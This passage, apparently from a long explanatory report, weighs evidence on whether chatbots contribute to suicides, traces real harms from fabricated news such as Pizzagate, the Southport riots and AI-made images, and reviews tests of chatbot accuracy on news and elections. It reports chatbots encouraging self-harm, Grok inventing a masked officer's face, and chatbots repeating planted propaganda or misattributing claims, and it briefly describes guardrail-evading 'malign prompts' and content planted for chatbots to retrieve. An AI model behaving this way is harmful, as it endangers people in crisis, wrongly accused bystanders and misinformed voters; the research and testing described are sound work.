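The results for therapy chatbots also do not carry over easily to ChatGPT. Developers of a therapy chatbot choose a treatment method and design the conversation around it, while a conversation with a general chatbot may move from homework to romantic role-play to a suicidal crisis. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, conclude that the benefit depends on clinical design and does not come from the technology itself.

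In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. About 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

The Replika users may well be right about its effect on them, but suicidal thoughts often pass, and the survey had no comparison group. It also could not include anyone who had died, and it would have missed people who gave up Replika because it made them feel worse. The adolescents who said that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm were making the same kind of judgment, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set of reports as proof and dismiss the other.

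The Reddit study and the student survey can both be right about Replika. If Replika helped 3% of users a great deal but left a larger group slightly worse off, users could still be worse off on average.

### The case on each side

Østergaard argues that doctors already know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia, and believes the recorded cases are only a small part of the total. Yusen Zhai and Laura Shannonhouse, two professors who train therapists, make a broader case in the University of Florida's *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires. Here's what to do about it* (2026). The critics' best argument rests on both how chatbots behave and how many people in crisis use them. Some chatbots have encouraged self-harm in real conversations, and replay tests show that models respond very differently to the same distressed user. If one in 1,000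 of the 1.2 million people in crisis got a harmful reply each week, that would be 1,200 people.

Critics can also attribute the lack of better evidence to poor monitoring. According to a 2025 report in Psychiatric Times, nobody had systematically tracked the harms, and companies did not report them openly. If so, the lack of proof does not show that chatbots are safe.

The most prominent defender of the other position is OpenAI, which argues that the lawsuits concern complex cases with many factors that the first court filings often leave out. Reverse causation strengthens this argument, because people already at risk may seek out chatbots. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports that nearly half of users with mental health conditions turn to generative AI for psychological support. One would therefore expect many chatbot conversations before suicides even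 if chatbots caused none of them, just as one would expect many calls to helplines. Taking chatbots away could also lead to deaths if some of the Replika users are right that the chatbot helped them.

Both positions can be partly right, since earlier risk factors do not rule out a contribution from the chatbot, as Adam Raine's case showed. Chatbots have likely contributed to some suicides, given what they wrote to people in crisis. It is not known whether they have raised or lowered the total number, and the current evidence does not make either answer much more likely.

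### Studies that could tell the explanations apart

Research on the harms has grown quickly but relies heavily on weak study designs. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 articles, many of which discuss possible risks, test chatbots on invented cases or report correlations. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. Such studies could show whether a change in the chatbot's replies usually comes before or after a change in the patient.

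Another study design would match each user who died by suicide with several living users of similar age and history who had expressed similar suicidal thoughts in the same month. Reviewers who did not know who had died would then rate the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot had encouraged suicide more often in conversations with those who died, that would be evidence that it contributed to the deaths, but not proof, because people in deeper trouble may also draw worse replies from a chatbot.

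Studying sudden changes to a chatbot avoids much of that problem. When OpenAI updates or withdraws a model, millions of people get different replies for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. About 1,370 suicides would be expected each week among 800 million users, and chance would typically move that number by about 37, its square root. A 10% rise in one week would add 137 deaths, well beyond the usual variation. Researchers could detect an effect of that size if they could link accounts to death records and rule out other causes. An effect limited to a small group of users would be much harder to detect.

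Randomised trials would give the clearest answer, but Yuan and colleagues consider it neither practical nor ethical to assign people to companion chatbots at random. This is a strong objection to giving a suicidal person a chatbot that researchers expect to do harm, though it doesn't rule out every trial. Kuta, Novak and colleagues randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026).

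A company could also compare two responses to a crisis that experts consider equally acceptable, such as two ways of connecting a user with a helpline. Suppose that 1% of people given one response would attempt suicide within three months, compared with 0.9% of those given the other. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals could recruit 300,000 people, but OpenAI estimated that four times as many were in this situation in a single week. The company would still have to follow up with participants, with their consent, to find out whether they had attempted suicide.

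Any such result would apply most directly to the models studied. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly to role-play and creative writing about suicide. A study of deaths in 2025 might therefore overstate the danger today's chatbots pose to users who ask for help directly, but be more accurate for those who express despair only in a story.

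## What has happened when people acted on fabricated news?

Fabricated news is an invented report, image or video presented as news, whether people or AI made it. A fabricated report can reach millions of people, whereas a chatbot's answer normally reaches one user. Someone can get hurt even if only a few of those millions act on the report.

### An armed investigation in Washington

In late 2016, people spread a rumour online that Hillary Clinton and other leading Democrats ran a Satanic child abuse ring from Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. It began on message boards, where users claimed to find code words in emails stolen from the chairman of Clinton's presidential campaign. News organisations soon debunked the story, which became known as "Pizzagate".

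On December 4, Edgar Maddison Welch walked into the restaurant with an AR-15 rifle and a revolver. He had driven there from North Carolina to investigate the rumours, according to CBS News' *"Pizzagate" gunman sentenced to 4 years in prison*. He fired the rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Nobody was hurt, but the judge said Welch had "literally left psychological wreckage", Gresko (2017) reports in *'Pizzagate' gunman in D.C. sentenced to four years in prison*.

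Welch was in a sense checking the news before accepting it, but he thought the story likely enough to bring weapons. He found nothing, but that did not persuade everyone else. According to Courthouse News, people on message boards speculated that Democrats had arranged the shooting as a "false flag", an event staged to discredit the theory.

### A false cure in Iran

When COVID-19 reached Iran in early 2020, false claims spread that drinking alcohol could prevent or cure it. On social media, people forwarded one such claim, that a British teacher had recovered thanks to whisky and honey. Alcohol is illegal for most Iranians, so those who wanted it usually had to buy it from bootleggers.

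*Double trouble* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues, 2020) cites local news reports that, as demand rose, bootleggers used bleach to remove the colour from industrial alcohol and sold it. Much of the alcohol on sale contained methanol, which looks like the alcohol in drinks but can blind or kill. Hundreds of people died. All 31 provinces reported poisonings, and 26 reported deaths, according to *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning*.

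Some of these people may not have believed in the cure. Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues say only that the false claims "seemingly" triggered the outbreak. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* reports that people also bought ethanol as a disinfectant because hand sanitiser had become scarce, and that some sellers passed off methanol as ethanol. Other victims may have been drinking as usual. The rumour probably increased the number of buyers, but the sellers' fraud made the alcohol so deadly. The World Health Organization warned that alcohol does not protect against the virus, but this warning could not help buyers identify methanol.

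### The wrong name in Southport

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Within hours, people online were claiming that he was "Ali Al-Shakati", an asylum seeker who had arrived by small boat. The name was invented, and the boy police had arrested was born in Cardiff.

The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots* traces the first post of the name to a British woman who said she got it from someone in Southport. An obscure website called Channel3Now then published the name and claimed that the security services knew of the suspect. Its post on X appeared at 5:51 that afternoon and had close to two million views before it disappeared, the newspaper reports. Accounts with large followings repeated the name.

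Merseyside Police said the next day that the name was incorrect, but they did not give the real one, because English law restricts naming suspects under 18 and releasing facts that might prejudice a trial. A parliamentary committee later concluded that such limits had created "an information vacuum", Arab News reports in *UK report says outdated laws hampered fight against misinformation during anti-immigrant violence* (2025). TikTok suggested the false name to people who searched for "Southport" even after the police denial, according to *From rumours to riots*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism.

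Rioters in Southport injured 39 police officers on July 30, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Over the following nights, crowds in other towns attacked mosques, libraries and housing for asylum seekers. GNET says the false name given for the attacker "directly gave rise" to the first riot. The timing and the rioters' targets make that plausible, but the name cannot explain everything that followed, because some of the worst violence came the weekend after a judge allowed the media to identify the attacker on August 1. By then many rioters either did not believe the correction or were angry about immigration for other reasons.

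AI's part in the Southport riots is easy to exaggerate. Accounts of the first day describe a false name in ordinary text, which a person apparently posted first. LSE's *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025), the page for a short explanatory video, gives AI images a leading role, and they may have stirred up anger once the riots were under way. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* describes Channel3Now's stories as "possibly AI-generated", but nobody has shown that AI wrote the one with the false name. The software that recommended posts and searches, which is AI in a broader sense, has a better documented role than generative AI.

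### Smoke over the Pentagon

On the morning of May 22, 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture on Twitter showed black smoke rising beside the Pentagon. The earliest post the news agency AFP found came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the picture's original source remained unknown, according to The New Arab. *Stock market wobbles after AI-generated image of Pentagon explosion* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) reports that the Russian state broadcaster RT shared the picture, as did an account that posed as the news service Bloomberg and carried Twitter's blue verification tick.

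Just after 10 a.m., while a fake AI photo of an explosion at the Pentagon was spreading online, the S&P 500 index of large American companies was down about 0.3%. The index recovered as news spread that the photo was fake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The Pentagon's police and the local fire department had jointly denied any explosion. Snopes, a fact-checking site, says only that the photo "may have" caused the dip. Share prices often move by 0.3% for no obvious reason, but the timing makes a link likely.

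A hoax with no picture moved the market far more than the Pentagon picture had. On April 7, 2025, a post on X claimed that the White House was considering a pause in President Trump's new tariffs. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated it, analysts discussed it live on the business channel CNBC, and Reuters published a headline that cited CNBC. The value of American shares swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Pentagon dip came to roughly $100 billion, given that the companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $35 trillion in May 2023. Investors already hoped for a pause, and they heard the claim from news organisations they relied on. Trump did announce a pause two days later.

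### A broken bridge in Lancaster

A small earthquake shook north-west England on the night of December 3, 2025. Soon afterwards, a picture on social media showed Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge with part of its wall collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half and sent a team to inspect it. The bridge was intact. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

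Lord Hendy, the rail minister, later told Parliament that the picture was AI-generated. Two weeks after the incident, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that AI was suspected but the picture's origin was unverified.

### A face and a name in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. By that evening, pictures supposedly showing his face were circulating. PolitiFact (2026) found that users on X had uploaded images of the officer and asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask. Grok did so by making up the part of the face that the mask had covered.

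An image generator cannot recover the face behind a mask. It produces a likely face instead, much as a language model that lacks a date produces a likely one. Anyone who took the result for the officer's real face was trusting Grok for information it could not have had.

The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the picture. By the next morning, people were venting their anger at two men of that name who had nothing to do with the shooting, according to WRVO's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find its Facebook page under attack. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which denied any known link with the officer and blamed "a coordinated online disinformation campaign". Nobody has established where the name came from, so it is unclear how much of this was coordinated.

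The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* says that the picture led to the misidentification. The picture probably did make the story more convincing, but a person had to attach a name to the made-up face. In Southport, a false name had done much greater damage with no face attached.

### A wolf in Daejeon

A young wolf called Neukgu escaped from a zoo in the South Korean city of Daejeon on April 8, 2026. Hours later, a 40-year-old man posted a picture of it trotting down a street, which he had made with AI. The search team moved to a different area because of the picture, and officials showed it at a press briefing. It also prompted an emergency text message to residents, according to PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026). The city government and major news outlets shared the picture, The Star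 reports in *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026).

Police arrested a man for obstructing officials by deception after he spread an AI image of an escaped wolf, and he told them he had done it "just for fun". They said the picture had delayed the wolf's capture "by as many as nine days", according to The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf* (2026). The delay was probably shorter, because the wolf was free for only nine days before rescuers caught it on April 17, and the police figure would be right only if searchers could otherwise have caught it almost immediately. A school closed and hundreds of police, firefighters and soldiers joined the search, but these were responses to the wolf's real escape.

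### Belief or caution?

| Case | Part played by AI | Who acted | Likely reason | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2016 | None | One armed man | Belief | Gunfire and lasting fear |
| Iran, 2020 | None known | People who bought alcohol | Partly belief | Hundreds of deaths |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Apparently made the picture | Investors | Mostly caution | A brief fall in share prices |
| Southport, 2024 | Unproven | Crowds | Belief and existing anger | Riots and injuries |
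| Lancaster, 2025 | Probably made the picture | Network Rail | Caution | 32 delayed services |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | Made the picture | Social media users | Belief | Abuse of two uninvolved men |
| Daejeon, 2026 | Made the picture | Searchers and city officials | Belief and caution | A misdirected search |

Network Rail's managers did not need to believe the picture of the bridge. Hendy (2025), in *Railways*, explains that they treated it like a phone call from a member of the public, stopping trains while they checked the facts. If *p* is the probability that a report is true, *L* the cost of letting a train run onto a broken bridge and *D* the cost of a delay, stopping is the better choice whenever

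*pL* > *D*

If an accident would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay, managers should stop the trains when there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that the damage is real. The chance is well above that when a picture of a broken bridge appears shortly after an earthquake.

Investors may have reasoned in a similar way about the Pentagon. If a real attack would have cut share prices by 5%, a fall of 0.3% implies that investors, on average, saw only about a 6% chance that the attack was real. Some who didn't believe the picture may have sold anyway because they expected others to sell.

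The searchers in Daejeon are harder to classify. Texting people a warning about a wolf takes little effort and makes sense even if the sighting is doubtful. Moving the search is a bigger decision, because it takes people away from places where the wolf might be. Officials also showed the picture at a briefing, which gave it an authority that an anonymous post would have lacked.

The worst harm in these cases came from people believing fabricated news, and none of it is known to have depended on generative AI. In February 2026, rumours about child kidnappers led to a series of mob attacks in the Indian state of Jharkhand. One mob targeted a woman, and another attacked five Hindu holy men. Local officials blamed misleading messages and videos and identified more than 300 accounts that had allegedly spread the rumours, according to Outlook India's *Fear Of Child Kidnapping Triggers Violence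 Across Jharkhand* (2026). The report does not mention AI. A few well-known cases cannot show that AI fakes are less dangerous than other lies, but they do show that a lie can lead to attacks without being technically sophisticated.

### What AI made easier

Before generative AI, skilled people could already fake a photograph of a broken bridge, but they needed editing software and time. A hoax about a breaking event works best in the hours before anyone knows the facts, and the pictures in Lancaster and Daejeon both appeared within hours of a real event. AI also makes such pictures easy enough to create on a whim. The man in Daejeon wanted only to amuse himself, and might not have bothered if it had taken him an evening's work.

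AI-written news has also become more realistic. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that readers do little better than chance at telling it from human-written news in some styles. This makes fakes harder to spot from their wording, but the finding doesn't measure whether people believe false stories, since a story can be true or false whoever wrote it.

Other conditions for harm have changed much less. Many rioters in England were already hostile to immigrants, just as Welch was ready to believe the worst of leading Democrats. In Daejeon and in the tariff hoax, organisations that people normally trust passed on the false report. The speed of correction also mattered. Officials could deny an explosion at the Pentagon within minutes because anyone nearby could see there was none. Police in Southport waited until the next day and then withheld the true name.

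The number of people who see a fake is a poor guide to the harm it does. After unrest in France on October 17, 2026, AI-generated pictures circulated as evidence of an attack on an elderly couple. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026), one post passed three million views within two days, and the Paris prosecutor's office had no information to support the claim. No violence is known to have resulted from the pictures. The report of the broken bridge, by contrast, had to reach only Network Rail.

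### Are the fears overblown?

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a larger supply of false news is unlikely to have much effect, because anyone who wants it can already find more than they could ever read. Most people see very little of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan, and AI does not make that group larger.

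Simon and colleagues also doubt that more convincing fakes would change much. Photo editing has existed for decades, and fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with sophisticated fakes. AI can also improve reliable news. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 news stories people read are false, and AI makes the false ones 10% more appealing, so that people read two more of them. Reliable news would need to become only about 0.2% more appealing for people to read two more reliable stories. AI would therefore have to help false news more than 49 times as much as reliable news before it added more false stories than reliable ones to what people read. Simon and colleagues put this factor at 20 to 100, which would fit false shares of roughly 5% and 1% respectively. This way of counting is generous to AI, because even if people read two more stories of each kind, the false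 share would rise slightly, from 2% to about 2.2%.

They point out that the main expense in tailoring false news to each reader is reaching people, not writing the message, and that targeted political advertising usually has small effects. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay make the same argument about voting.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media. Their 2023 statement that language models held no direct information about their users is now out of date, because many chatbots remember earlier conversations. They also exclude chatbots' own errors about the news.

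*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading article written by AI affected people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. Correcting the article's content afterwards significantly reduced its influence, but warning people in advance about AI as a source did not, although it made them trust AI-generated information less in general. So AI can write an article that misleads people, but the experiments did not test whether a human writer would have misled them just as well. They also did not test the sceptics' main point, that few people see such articles, because the participants had no choice about what to read.

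The most detailed recent evidence on real AI fakes supports parts of both positions. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact had published between January 2025 and March 2026. Each concerned a false or misleading claim in which AI might have played a part. They judged that 46 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as riots, fraud, damage to health or serious abuse. The other 66 had little or none:

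- In 24 cases, too few people believed the claim.
- In 19, the topic was inconsequential.
- In 17, the claim was only slightly inaccurate.
- In the remaining six, the people who believed it lacked the motive or the means to act on it.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed what the claims could do, so the 46 cases are not a count of actual harms. The cases also don't show what share of all AI fakes is dangerous, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking. Full Fact was certain of AI's involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases. Still, the reasons most of the claims were harmless fit the real cases well. Welch, for example, acted on a rumour he believed, and he had a motive, a car and a rifle.

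Lancaster gives critics of the "overblown" view a better argument. Simon and colleagues are probably right that more fakes would do little to change what the average reader believes. But Network Rail cannot ignore pictures of broken bridges as a reader can ignore a headline. Suppose it received 100 genuine pictures of damage a year and 10 fakes. If the fakes rose to 1,000, the chance that any one picture was genuine would fall from 91% to 9%, which is still far above 1 in 10,000. Unless managers found a faster way to check, they would have to stop the trains 1,100 times a year instead of 110, even if they no longer believed most of the pictures.

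## How accurate are chatbots about the news, and do readers notice the errors?

A chatbot asked about a fabricated report may expose it or repeat it, and more people now use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 *Digital News Report*. The share who used a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford, although Press Gazette notes that it did not rise in the UK or the US. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) still calls these users a small share of the public.

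Estimates of how many people use AI to learn about elections vary widely. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC before the November 2026 midterms, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five had used it to look up election information (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). In a third poll, described in the newsletter Anchor Change, only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide how to vote.

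Question wording probably explains part of the gap. People may also disagree about what counts as using AI, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that about 60% of Americans say they read such summaries, but only about 10% say they get news from chatbots.

### The broadcasters' test

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest international test of chatbots' answers about the news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Journalists from these broadcasters then judged about 3,000 answers.

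An EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. The figure rises to 81% when minor problems are included, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

Nearly half the answers had a significant problem, but not all of those were false. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for example when an assistant credited a broadcaster with an incorrect claim the broadcaster had never made. About 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Gemini raised the overall sourcing figure considerably, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

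The EBU and BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study but concluded that assistants were still not a reliable way to get news. The journalists knew their subject well, but they were judging products that compete with their employers for readers. They did not grade ordinary news articles or search results the same way, so the study cannot show whether people who use assistants are worse informed than people who don't. The companies have also updated their products since 2025.

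### What happens when the question contains a falsehood

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. It chooses ten claims and asks about each in three ways. For example, one false claim is that Ukraine bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it. An innocent prompt would ask whether Ukraine bombed the monastery. A leading prompt would assume that Ukraine did and ask why. A malign prompt might ask for a news article presenting the claim as fact. Euronews (2025) describes malign prompts as attempts to get around the chatbot's guardrails.

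NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on false claims in January 2026, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard ran the test again in May, but its public announcement didn't include an overall rate.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), an earlier result that caused more alarm, compared August 2024 with August 2025. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

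| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots repeated more falsehoods and also debunked more because they had stopped declining to answer. The share of their answers that repeated falsehoods rose from 26% to 35%, a real decline in quality but much less than a doubling. Readers who would have turned to a good newspaper after a refusal were worse off, but those who would have believed the rumour anyway had a better chance of seeing it corrected.

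The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* reports that Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, repeated false claims in response to 10% of innocent prompts, 70% of leading ones and 90% of malign ones when tested in French. The test used ten prompts of each kind, so the overall rate was 57%. If 90% of real questions were innocent, 9% leading and 1% malign, the rate would be about 16%.

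Critics call the leading and malign prompts a trick to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some real users want their assumptions confirmed, and that propagandists use chatbots to write propaganda. Both are good reasons to run the test. But a propagandist who asks for a false article isn't deceived by it, so a rate that includes malign prompts overstates how often chatbots mislead the person asking.

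In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each story, but NPR left out malign prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the false premise in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery.

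NPR also ran the questions through four search engines, which failed more often than the chatbots, even though a search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions. An example from Meta AI shows why these answers are hard to score. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped earlier would have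 been misinformed rather than left doubtful.

### Answers for voters

De la Fuente and colleagues, at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten American states and compared the answers with official information. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late.

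De la Fuente and colleagues say that the 12% of answers that were outdated or wrong could meaningfully mislead a voter. By their own definitions, the share of misleading answers may be higher, because they separately classed answers as incomplete if someone who followed them could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. But they chose states that had recently changed their election laws, where mistakes are more likely.

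The six models differed widely in accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, compared with 61% and 38% for Muse Spark. All six usually rejected false claims about elections, and each endorsed misleading claims in no more than 4% of its English answers.

In a much larger test that autumn, Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go to vote on the wrong day.

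Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four were wrong or outdated on an average of about 7%. The products gave no answer in 14% of cases in English and 32% in Spanish.

NPR covered this test in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's objection also applies to the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, who accessed every model except Meta's through such an interface.

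Schaul and Duncan, of the *Washington Post*, asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county and collected more than 3,000. Of these guides, 48% did not name the congressional district, and 22% of those that did name one got it wrong, so only about two in five named the right district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ made the most mistakes, each giving the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest, mainly because they seldom named a district.

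Amazon told Schaul and Duncan that it had found the cause and paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic cited their partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results.

The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and just under 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". The failures without a factual error concerned bias or the choice of sources, on which careful readers may disagree. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, misread the 90% figure as meaning that chatbots get facts wrong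 "nearly every time".

### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from inaccurate web pages that chatbots find through search. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a website with the same error. The site's owner, who labels much of its content as AI-generated, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he told the *Post*. The States United Democracy Center also tested chatbots on voting questions. It found the answers technically accurate but often incomplete, and says chatbots often rely on crowdsourced websites instead of official ones.

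De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between the kinds of sources a model cited and its accuracy. For example, Muse Spark's answers were wrong about as often when they cited social media as when they did not.

A model can also attach a claim to a source that doesn't contain it. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual claims in Google's AI summaries and found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up. Google said that its summaries sometimes combine several pages. In the *Le Point* answer, Meta AI instead repeated a false attribution that was already in the propaganda. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

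Chatbots give outdated answers when old pages, or facts learned in training, outweigh newer ones. When the *Washington Post* asked for a voter guide for an address in Maryland, Google's AI Mode replied that Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January 2026. When de la Fuente and colleagues tested DeepSeek, it relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers. Elections are especially prone to this error because the same offices, forms and deadlines recur with different names and dates.

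Some people publish falsehoods partly so that chatbots will find them. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles that the pro-Russian Pravda network published in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim, far more than a human audience needs. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 NewsGuard asked chatbots about one planted story, which accused a Moldovan politician of comparing Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

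Such planting works best when few reliable pages cover the subject. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give false information more often when there are many doubtful sources and few good ones. In the NPR test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned media more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may not have caused the failures, because a story that only propagandists have covered would lead to both more such citations and more mistakes.

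Fact checks sometimes help to fill the gap, but Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models about claims it had investigated, both before and after it published its articles. The supply of good articles may also shrink. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that publishers could lose the visitors who pay for their work if people read only the chatbot's version.

### Few readers are in a position to notice

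The people who graded these answers had the correct ones or knew how to find them, whereas ordinary readers usually ask because they don't know the answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 20% of American adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

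These figures suggest that most errors go unnoticed, but they do not measure how many do. Someone who rarely clicks may still spot a mistake about a familiar subject. Readers may also discover some errors without checking, though perhaps too late. A voter with a guide that lists the wrong candidates will see different names on the ballot, but a voter with the wrong registration deadline may find out only after it has passed.

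Other answers give advice that could decide someone's vote, though a fact-checker would find little wrong in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced to the final round.

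### When AI checks the facts

In Anchor Change's poll, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, wanted to use it to check claims. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024) reports an early experiment that gave reason for concern. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans about 40 political headlines, half of them true, and showed some participants ChatGPT's verdict on each.

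ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by people did. Belief in true headlines fell when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose when it was unsure about them, perhaps because readers took the lack of a clear warning as a good sign. There is little evidence for that rise, because ChatGPT was unsure about at most two of the 20 false headlines. The model tested was also an early one without web search.

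Because most news is true, even a low error rate on true headlines can produce many wrong warnings. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 headlines are false, and a checker flags 90% of the false ones but also 10% of the true ones. It would issue 18 correct warnings and 98 wrong ones.

People usually ask a chatbot to check posts they already doubt, so more of its warnings should be right. On X, users can do this by tagging Grok in a reply. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines more than 1.6 million fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity's bot on the platform. In a small sample, each bot agreed with professional fact-checkers somewhat more than half the time, less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

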